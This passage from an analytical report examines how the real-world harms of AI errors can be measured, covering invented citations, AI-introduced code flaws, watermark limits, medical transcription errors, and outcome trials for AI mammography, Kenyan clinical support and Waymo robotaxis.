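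Very few of these errors had been corrected. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the 2,810 flagged papers remained uncorrected, which means journals had corrected or retracted about 45. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 preprints with unmatched references to their journal versions and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he became interested in the problem after a chatbot added a false reference to his own commentary. He had checked the references because he knew about the risk, but he missed the false one until an editor questioned it.

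The people most likely to be harmed are readers, including doctors who rely on reviews of the evidence. Review articles had a 57% higher rate of fabrication per paper than other types. But both studies counted errors and did not follow any patients. Many invented references support a sentence that is true anyway, and nobody has established how many of the errors did harm.

A developer can't learn from either study whether its own model was responsible. *The Lancet* audit couldn't even establish that AI was the cause, since commercial "paper mills" also sell fraudulent manuscripts. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that an audit of published papers can't show which models invent references, or how often.

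Authors sometimes explain how an error got in. In July 2026 the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary nine months after publishing it, because most of its dozen or so references could not be found. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports that the commentary's authors admitted they had given Microsoft Copilot a list of PubMed numbers to turn into formatted references and hadn't checked the result.

### Security flaws in AI-written code

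Programmers usually keep their code in Git, a system that records every change. Each saved set of changes, called a commit, has an author, a date and a message. Some AI coding tools add a mark to the commit, such as a line naming Claude as co-author. If someone later finds a security flaw, an investigator can trace the faulty lines back to the commit that introduced them and look for such a mark.

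Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* checks whether publicly disclosed flaws came from code that AI helped to write. It starts with a security advisory, a public notice describing a flaw, and looks for the commit that fixed the flaw. It then finds the earlier commit that added the faulty lines and checks it for marks left by any of 40 AI tools. Finally, it uses a language model to assess whether that commit caused the flaw or merely touched the same file.

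Between May 1, 2025 and March 24, 2026, the tracker linked 78 flaws to AI. It scanned 46,831 advisories, but only 24% of them, or about 11,200, had a fix it could use. The 78 are about 0.7% of the flaws it could trace. AI's actual share could be higher, because AI could have written any of the others without leaving evidence.

Hanqing Zhao, one of the Georgia Tech researchers, described an earlier total of 74 as a lower bound. His example, in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, was OpenClaw, an AI agent program with more than 300 advisories. He said AI seemed to have written much of its code, but somebody had removed most of the signs of this, so the team could confirm only about 20 cases.

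The monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. As with the incident databases, the count could rise without the code getting worse, for instance if more tools start leaving marks.

Whether a commit carries a mark depends on the tool and its settings. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, point out that Claude Code users can replace its co-author line with any text, and Cursor users can turn its line off. A popular code editor's default for naming GitHub Copilot as co-author changed in three consecutive releases. Programmers also often use a squash merge, which combines several commits into one before adding them to the main project. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) warns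 that this erases the marks.

The result also depends on which marks a researcher searches for. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found 850,157 Claude Code commits by combining two methods. Searching only for commits authored by the tool's own account, a common method in studies of AI use, would have found 28,154 of them (3.3%). Other tools leave almost no trace in commits. An earlier dataset contained GitHub Copilot configuration files in 92,276 projects, but fewer than 0.5% of commits showed signs of Copilot.

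Horikawa and colleagues tested whether software could recognize AI commits after the marks identifying them were removed. About 6% of the commits in their test came from known AI agents. Only a third of the commits that their best detector flagged in the full test were among these. Some of the apparent false alarms may have been AI commits, since the team had to count every commit that originally had no mark as human. The detector relied mainly on message length and the size of the change, so an agent's commits would be harder to detect if a programmer told it to write shorter messages.

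Lost marks also distort comparisons between AI and human code. Suppose a project has 60,000 human commits, 1% of which contain a flaw, and 40,000 AI commits, 2% of which contain one. Suppose also that half of the AI commits have lost their marks.

| Invented example | Commits | Flawed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, marked | 20,000 | 400 | 2% |
| AI, unmarked | 20,000 | 400 | 2% |
| Human | 60,000 | 600 | 1% |
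| Everything unmarked | 80,000 | 1,000 | 1.25% |

Counting the unmarked commits as human-written would make AI code appear 1.6 times as likely as human code to be flawed, when it was really twice as likely. The rate for marked commits is correct here because the marks disappeared at random. If careless programmers were more likely to remove them, that rate would be too low as well.

The tracker also includes only flaws that someone has already found and fixed, so under-reporting affects it too. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) uses a classifier instead of marks to identify AI code, including in more than 7,000 changes linked to known flaws, but its security analysis also starts from disclosed flaws. Neither method can detect an undiscovered flaw in a company's private code. If an attacker uses such a flaw to steal customer data, the customers are harmed but are unlikely ever to learn who or what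 wrote the faulty lines.

### Watermarks, signed records and labels

Commit labels are one kind of provenance mark, a mark attached to an output to show where it came from. Another kind is a watermark, which is part of the text or image itself. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described a well-known design for text in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks each word, software uses a secret key and the previous word to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, then nudges the model towards the green ones. Readers see ordinary prose, but someone with the key can count the green words.

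If half the vocabulary is green each time, an unmarked text of 200 words should contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7. A text with 140 green words is 5.7 standard deviations above the average, which would almost never happen by chance.

If the user rewrites half of the text, the count of green words falls to about 120, or 2.8 standard deviations above average. Roughly one unmarked text in 400 would score that high, so a search of a million documents would produce thousands of false alarms. Short texts are hard to identify even when unedited. A 20-word note with 14 green words is only 1.8 standard deviations above average.

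Signed metadata is a record stored with a file that gives details such as which program made the file and when. A cryptographic signature shows whether anyone has altered the record since. Signed metadata works well for a photograph or PDF that stays intact, but a screenshot doesn't include the record, and neither does text copied from a chatbot into an email. Many websites also strip metadata from uploaded files.

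All these marks are much stronger evidence when present than when absent, because a person can remove them, often without meaning to, and someone running an open-weight model can leave out watermarking altogether. It is safer for the deployer to keep its own record of the tool and version. Horikawa and colleagues recommend something similar for code, since no later analysis can recover a lost mark.

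Even a perfectly reliable marker of AI use may show only that AI helped. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* cites an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. If nearly every paper has such signs, they are little help in determining whether AI or the author introduced a particular mistake. To find out, an investigator would need the AI's original draft as well as the final version.

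### Medical transcripts and notes

A hospital usually knows which notes its AI tool drafted, so AI-written text is easier to identify there than in published work. The notes are hard to check, however, because, as Zhao and colleagues observe, there is no equivalent of a publication index for the factual claims in a clinical note. The best evidence of what the patient said is a recording of the appointment.

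Recordings can reveal errors in AI transcripts. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, on 13,140 short recordings of people talking, many of whom had aphasia, a disorder that affects speech. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The researchers considered 38% of these inventions harmful, for instance because they added violence to an innocent story. The inventions read like normal speech, so a person with only the transcript would have had little reason to doubt them. The recordings weren't medical appointments, and the team tested Whisper in 2023, so the 1% is not an estimate for today's medical tools.

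In current note-taking tools, a language model usually then turns the transcript into a medical note. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors compare 450 AI-written notes with the consultation transcripts. Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained something the transcript didn't support. The doctors classed 44% of those as major, meaning they could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected.

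The doctors also looked for omissions, which checking whether citations exist can't reveal. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, 3.45% contained information that was wrongly missing from the notes. The team was testing different prompts and methods, so these rates don't describe any one product. The rates also include errors in drafts, and a doctor in a clinic would have corrected some of those errors before they could hurt anybody.

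Comparing a note with its transcript can't reveal errors in the transcript itself. If the speech-recognition model adds a drug allergy that nobody mentioned, and the language model copies it into the note, the two documents will match. Only the recording, or someone's memory of the conversation, can show that both are wrong.

Some companies don't keep the recording. In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that Nabla, whose medical note-taking tool was based on Whisper, deleted the audio for data safety reasons. Deletion protects patients from leaks of private conversations, but it also means the doctor has to catch any mistake from memory, perhaps after a long day of appointments. A patient who reads the note may remember the conversation better, as some of those who spoke to Healthwatch did, but many patients never read it, so a wrong dose or allergy can stay in the file and harm them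 later.

A clinic could compromise by asking a random sample of patients for permission to keep their recordings for a month. Reviewers would compare each recording with the signed note, then delete the recording. If the sample had 1,000 appointments and one note in 50 contained a serious error, they would expect to find about 20 errors, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. Patients who refuse may differ from those who agree, and the clinic could no longer check an appointment outside the sample if something went wrong later. But the clinic would learn about errors that neither the doctor nor the patient had noticed, without keeping every recording.

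### Why invented citations dominate the known errors

Inspection is most useful for errors that stay in a document and contradict something an outsider can look up. It can reveal them even if everyone involved was satisfied and the person they might hurt has never heard of the document. It can't find errors in advice that someone read on a screen and followed, such as the traveller's visa answer, unless the chatbot's log survives. It is also less able to find omissions, bad judgement and errors in private letters, although an organization that keeps both its AI drafts and the original documents can check for those itself.

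Zhao and colleagues argue that errors are probably more common in government reports, legal filings and clinical notes than in science, because those fields have fewer ways to check for them. That is plausible, but their citation data can't test it, because models invent references partly as a result of being asked for them, and most clinical notes don't contain references.

The known errors can differ a lot from the full set. As an invented example, suppose AI tools make 21,000 errors in a country's court filings in a year.

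| Type of error (invented numbers) | Errors made | Share found | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cited case doesn't exist | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| The case exists but the filing misdescribes it | 10,000 | 2% | 200 |
| The filing leaves out an important argument | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

Invented cases make up 70% of the errors found but less than 5% of the errors made, so a developer that set its priorities by the last column would concentrate on the rarest type of error.

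If better models, or software that looks up every citation, reduced invented cases by 90% and changed nothing else, courts would find 50 of them instead of 500. Known errors of all kinds would fall by 63%, from 710 to 260, but total errors, found or not, would fall by only about 4%, from 21,000 to 20,100. The recent decline in Charlotin's database is good news about invented citations, but it is little evidence of whether lawyers' AI tools have become better at describing real cases.

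## Can the outcomes of AI use be followed up directly?

Reviewing documents can uncover an AI error that nobody noticed, but it rarely shows whether the error hurt anyone. To find that out, researchers have to learn what later happened to the people affected, who may have no idea that anything went wrong. They can do this in three ways, often in combination:

- In a randomized comparison, chance decides which cases an AI system is used for, and researchers compare the outcomes with those of the other cases.
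- In record linkage, they look people up in a register of outcomes, such as cancers or deaths.
- In a recontact survey, they ask a random sample of people how things turned out.

If chance decided who got the AI, people with and without it should be alike in other ways, so a difference in their outcomes too large to be luck probably comes from the AI. Nobody has to work out which individual cases the AI caused, a judgment that doctors could not make when treating heart attacks in patients taking rofecoxib.

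### Cancers that screening missed

If a radiologist overlooks a tumour on a mammogram, the woman gets an all-clear and has no reason to complain. She may later find it herself, as a lump, before her next appointment. Doctors call a cancer diagnosed between two screenings an interval cancer. Some interval cancers are new and fast-growing, so a single case doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake, but a screening method that misses more tumours should lead to more interval cancers.

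Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) counted these cancers in a trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The women had mammograms at four sites between April 2021 and December 2022, and software then randomly assigned each examination to one of two groups, which Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. In the group without AI, two radiologists read every examination, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, a program called Transpara scored the risk of cancer from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10 and one read the rest, with the program marking suspicious spots on the riskier images. This cut the number of readings by 44%.

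The researchers then waited at least two years and counted the interval cancers.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers (calculated from the published rates) | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers per woman, but the difference was not statistically significant. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more.

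The trial of 106,000 women still left this much doubt because only about 175 of them had an interval cancer, and the precision of the result depends mainly on that number. The researchers had chosen the trial's size to check that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and the upper limit of 18% just met that standard. They could rule out a large increase in interval cancers but not a small one. An 18% increase would mean about 320 more for every million women screened. They would have needed about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction.

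The increase in the share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence that women benefited. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers, but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 would presumably have been found at the next screening or later. Others might never have caused harm, in which case those women had treatment they didn't need. They are unlikely to complain about that either, since they will probably believe that screening saved their lives. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, a type that often stays harmless, so harmless cancers probably don't make up most of the 65.

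Interval cancers are themselves a stand-in for deaths. Kristina Lång, the senior researcher, told Live Science that they are a "very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". A radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) pointed out that the trial didn't assess long-term outcomes and tested one AI system in one country.

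Counting deaths would require following even more people, which is practical only if researchers can use existing records. In AgeX, a British trial of extra breast screening unrelated to AI, the University of Oxford randomized 4.5 million women in small clusters and is following them through routine health service records for a decade or two. These records arrive late, so the team allows an average of three months for a death to appear and 15 months for a cancer.

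### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has completed three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda's AI Consult tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check what the officer typed into the patient's record. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up for something that might be dangerous, but the officer made all the decisions.

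*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits in early 2025 and compared clinicians who had the tool with those who didn't. Penda had randomly given it to about half of its clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Diagnostic errors were 16% less common with the tool, and treatment errors were 13% less common. The published figures imply that reviewers saw a diagnostic error in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and a treatment error in about 49% with it and 57% without it. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its staff took part.

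These rates are approximate because two physicians reviewing the same visit agreed only a little more often than chance on whether it contained an error (a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29). Clinicians with the tool also wrote longer notes, and a reviewer who sees only the notes can't always tell whether a clinician examined the patient better or just described the examination better.

Over the same period, Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports, or one for every 3,300 visits. Korom and colleagues found no report in which the AI's advice actively caused harm. That is mildly reassuring about those 12 cases, but reviewers found treatment errors in about half of the visits they sampled. With only 12 reports filed, hardly any of those errors can have led to one.

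Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those who answered, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 38.5% of the AI group answered. If everyone who didn't answer felt better, the true share still unwell in that group was about 1.5%, and if none of them did, it was 63%. The true share is probably much closer to 1.5%, but the calls alone can't establish that.

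The calls also showed that patients' behaviour can be a misleading sign of harm. Patients whom the physicians judged to have received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). A clinic that measured harm by return visits or visits to other doctors would therefore have concluded that inappropriate prescribing was safer. Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were reacting to whether they felt their need for medication, justified or not, had been met.

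In a second study, researchers lost touch with only about 1% of patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and randomized 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Research assistants phoned each patient on days 3 and 14, and kept trying daily if nobody answered. Even if all 61 patients lost from the AI group had done badly, its failure rate would have risen only from 2.2% to 3.4%. The loss was low partly because the researchers had excluded anyone unwilling or unable to take follow-up calls.

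The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or having a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Physicians who didn't know which group a patient was in judged whether treatment had failed. It failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 AI patients and 401 others, while another supplied 90 and 585. Neither the raw nor the adjusted figures establish that the tool helped or harmed patients.

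The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a rise from 2% to 2.4% would have taken roughly 32,000 patients in each group, assuming the same allowance the trial made for patients who share a clinician. The trial recorded 27 hospitalizations and 6 deaths, none of which independent reviewers linked to the tool. Simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the organizers decided not to extend the trial. Agweyu and colleagues call the AI assistance safe in the trial's abstract, as does NIHR Birmingham BRC in *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). Agweyu and colleagues are more careful in their discussion, where they warn against reading the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety.

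Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 42 to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Such a review can't reveal cases in which the tool showed green but should have raised an alarm. The phone calls could pick up the consequences of both kinds of mistake, if they appeared within two weeks.

As in the earlier study, physicians judged that clinicians with the tool had recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans, but patient outcomes did not clearly change. Patients' satisfaction scores were the same in both groups. A developer that knows its error rate has fallen therefore can't assume that harm has fallen by the same proportion.

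### Crashes per mile

Robotaxi companies can't run randomized trials on public streets, so they compare their cars with the people who already drive there. Waymo calculates that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. It estimates a rate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, which makes its own rate 82% lower. Its cars were in about 180 injury crashes over that distance, compared with about 1,020 expected for human drivers at the estimated rate.

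The comparison covers third parties, because Waymo counts a crash if anyone inside or outside its car was hurt, regardless of fault. It reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists. An injured pedestrian doesn't have to complain to Waymo, because the car's sensors detect the collision and federal rules require the company to report it.

According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), about half of human drivers' crashes and a third of those with injuries go unreported, partly because people want to avoid higher insurance premiums. Waymo therefore assumes that police records miss 32% of injury crashes and raises the human rate to match. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo makes no correction for crashes with serious injuries and finds a 95% reduction, though based on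 very few Waymo crashes.

The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. If a cyclist swerves to avoid one and hits a wall, the company may have to report the crash to the government, but it doesn't include it in these figures because police records don't count untouched vehicles either. Leaving these crashes out makes the comparison fairer, but anyone who wants to know the total harm done by robotaxis would need to add them back.

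Gizmodo noted that Waymo employees co-wrote much of the research, and that the cars had driven mostly on city streets, whereas about a quarter of human driving is on highways and freeways. Waymo excludes freeways from the human figures too, so its result is reasonable for city streets but doesn't apply to freeways. Critics also object that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says it can't easily calculate a rate for sober drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

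Waymo publishes its data, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quoted an expert who agreed that an independent analysis would be more credible but said nobody had done one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, has since done one. It found that Waymos had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, according to a July notice from Safe Home Alabama (2026). The IIHS counted only crashes that a person would typically report to the police, so it had to read the crash descriptions and judge whether each one qualified. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* criticized those judgements, for instance in cases where someone complained of pain but left the scene. Different judgements could change the 68% figure,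 but the IIHS would have to have been wrong very often for the difference to disappear.

Insurance claims offer a check on the safety of self-driving cars that doesn't rely on the operator's crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of third-party claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for the general driving population, and property damage claims were 88% lower. They were 90% and 86% lower than for drivers of the newest cars, which have better safety equipment. Waymo worked on the study with the insurer Swiss Re, so it wasn't fully independent.

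Nobody can do the same for Waymo's rivals. They have to report crashes but not miles driven, as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains.

### A follow-up study for a chatbot

No police records or cancer registry would show what happened after someone used a general chatbot, so a developer would have to ask users. It could randomly assign them to an old or new version of the model, as it already does in A/B tests, and keep each person on the same version until the follow-up. It would then pick conversations at random, at most one per person, and ask each user about the one picked. The sample must include people who left after one message and people who have stopped using the product, since the chatbot may have harmed some of them. To study slow harms such as dependence, the developer would have to sample people rather than conversations and ask about months of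 use.

The best time to ask depends on the harm. The traveller with the wrong visa advice would know within weeks, while a tax penalty might take more than a year to arrive. Asking too early misses harms that haven't happened yet, but if the developer waits too long, people will have forgotten what the chatbot told them. The developer could split the sample at random and ask one group after two weeks, another after three months and a third after a year.

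It would be better to ask users what they did after the conversation and what happened than to ask whether the chatbot harmed them, because only users who have already linked a harm to the chatbot would say yes. The traveller could say whether she followed the advice, travelled as planned and had to pay for anything unexpected. Reviewers who don't know which version of the chatbot she used could then compare her answers with the conversation. These questions would still miss the person who overpaid his tax without knowing it. To find his loss, the developer would have to ask a smaller group of users for permission to have an accountant check their tax returns.

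The number of people needed follows from a standard formula. If p₁ and p₂ are the rates of harm with the old and new versions, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The first section's example had one harm per 1,000 conversations. If a new version doubled that to two, p₁ would be 0.001 and p₂ 0.002, and each group would need about 23,500 people.

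| Harms per 1,000 uses, old version | Harms per 1,000 uses, new version | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 2,300 |
| 1 | 2 | 23,500 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 78,000 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.6 million |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 235,000 |

A popular chatbot has enough users for any of the sample sizes in the table. But those sizes include only people who answer. If 38.5% answered, as in Penda's first study, the developer would have to contact about 61,000 people in each group to detect the doubling.

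Mistaken answers make the required sample much larger still. If 1% of unharmed users blame the chatbot for something it didn't cause, the two versions would appear to harm about 11 and 12 people per 1,000, and the developer would need about 180,000 answers in each group to tell them apart. Reviewers could reduce this problem by rejecting claims that don't fit the conversation.

A larger sample doesn't help if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose the developer contacts 100,000 people, of whom 200 were harmed, and 40% of the unharmed answer.

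| Share of harmed people who answer (invented) | Harmed people in the results | Apparent rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, because many have left the product | 40 | 1 |
| 40%, the same as everyone else | 80 | 2 |
| 80%, because they are angry | 160 | 4 |

If harmed people are equally reluctant to answer in both groups, the ratio of harm rates between the versions is still accurate. It is inaccurate if the new version's mistakes also make harmed people less likely to answer. A version that harmed twice as many users, each half as likely to answer, would look no worse than the old one. The developer can check for this by taking a small random sample of the people who didn't answer and trying much harder to reach them, perhaps with a payment as well as repeated calls, which Agweyu and colleagues made to everyone.

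### People the survey would not reach

A survey of users wouldn't reach the tenant whose reference included a false debt. The letting agent who asked the AI to write the reference would honestly say it had caused no trouble.

The studies in Sweden and Kenya followed women and patients who never used the AI themselves, since the users were radiologists and clinical officers. This was possible because the deployer had a list of everyone affected. A chain of letting agents has a similar list. It could randomly choose which references its AI tool drafts, then compare how often landlords reject applicants with and without AI-drafted references. It could also ask a random sample of applicants to read their references and point out mistakes. A bank could do the same with letters to borrowers. The developer would need only the totals for each version of its model.

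Court records could help where an AI tool affects decisions that people can challenge. If a benefits office used AI to prepare a random half of its cases, tribunal records would show whether those decisions were overturned more often. The records would miss claimants who never appealed, but the comparison could still be useful if claimants in both halves were equally likely to appeal.

Insurers that cover doctors, lawyers and letting agents for mistakes see claims from many firms, which no single deployer does. They could ask at each renewal which AI tools a firm uses, then compare the number of claims per firm with and without them. Firms that adopt AI may be larger or more careful, so insurers would have to adjust for that or compare the same firm before and after adoption. But the tenant who never saw her reference would still be missing from the figures, because she had no reason to file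 a claim.

In the Wolf River Electric case, no deployer had a list of the businesses that Google's summaries described. A developer could instead choose a few thousand small companies at random, ask its own model the questions a customer might ask about each one, and send each company the answers to check. This would uncover false claims that the companies didn't know about. It couldn't measure lost sales, although the companies could say whether they had noticed an unexplained drop.

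### Cost, consent and privacy

If a completed interview costs $10, the 47,000 interviews needed to detect a doubling would cost $470,000 for one comparison between two versions. A large developer could afford that, but a clinic or a charity could not. Linking to existing records costs much less per person once someone has built the system, which is why AgeX can follow millions of people.

Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. The Swedish results came out almost five years after the first woman enrolled. Penda's trial tested GPT-4o in mid-2025, but its results weren't published until June 2026, long after OpenAI had replaced that model as ChatGPT's default. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time. Long studies can still show which kinds of error tend to hurt people, and developers can then look for those errors in newer versions.

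The Swedish trial didn't ask for written consent. Its screening invitations explained the study and let women opt out, and only 172 of about 106,000 did. Agweyu and colleagues asked for it, and 322 of 10,913 eligible patients (about 3%) refused. People in both studies were dealing with a health service in person, and far more would probably refuse a chatbot company. A notice with a way to opt out seems reasonable when a developer assigns users to one of two versions it would release anyway. Linking someone's conversations to their tax or medical records is far more intrusive and should need explicit permission. However, users who are asked beforehand may be more careful with the advice than usual, because they know that someone will check how it turned out.

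The developer also has to keep each sampled conversation, and a way of contacting the user, until the follow-up is over. It can limit the privacy risk by doing this only for people who have agreed and by deleting the link between the conversation and the contact details afterwards. The invitation should not reveal the subject of the conversation until the user has signed in, because a message asking how a question about divorce turned out could appear on a phone that the user's husband can see.

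Third parties never agreed to the developer's terms and may not want the developer to have their details, so the deployer should be the one to contact them. For example, if an AI-written reference lists a debt that a tenant doesn't owe, a letter from the letting agent might be the first she hears of the reference. It would also let her correct the error before she applies for another flat.
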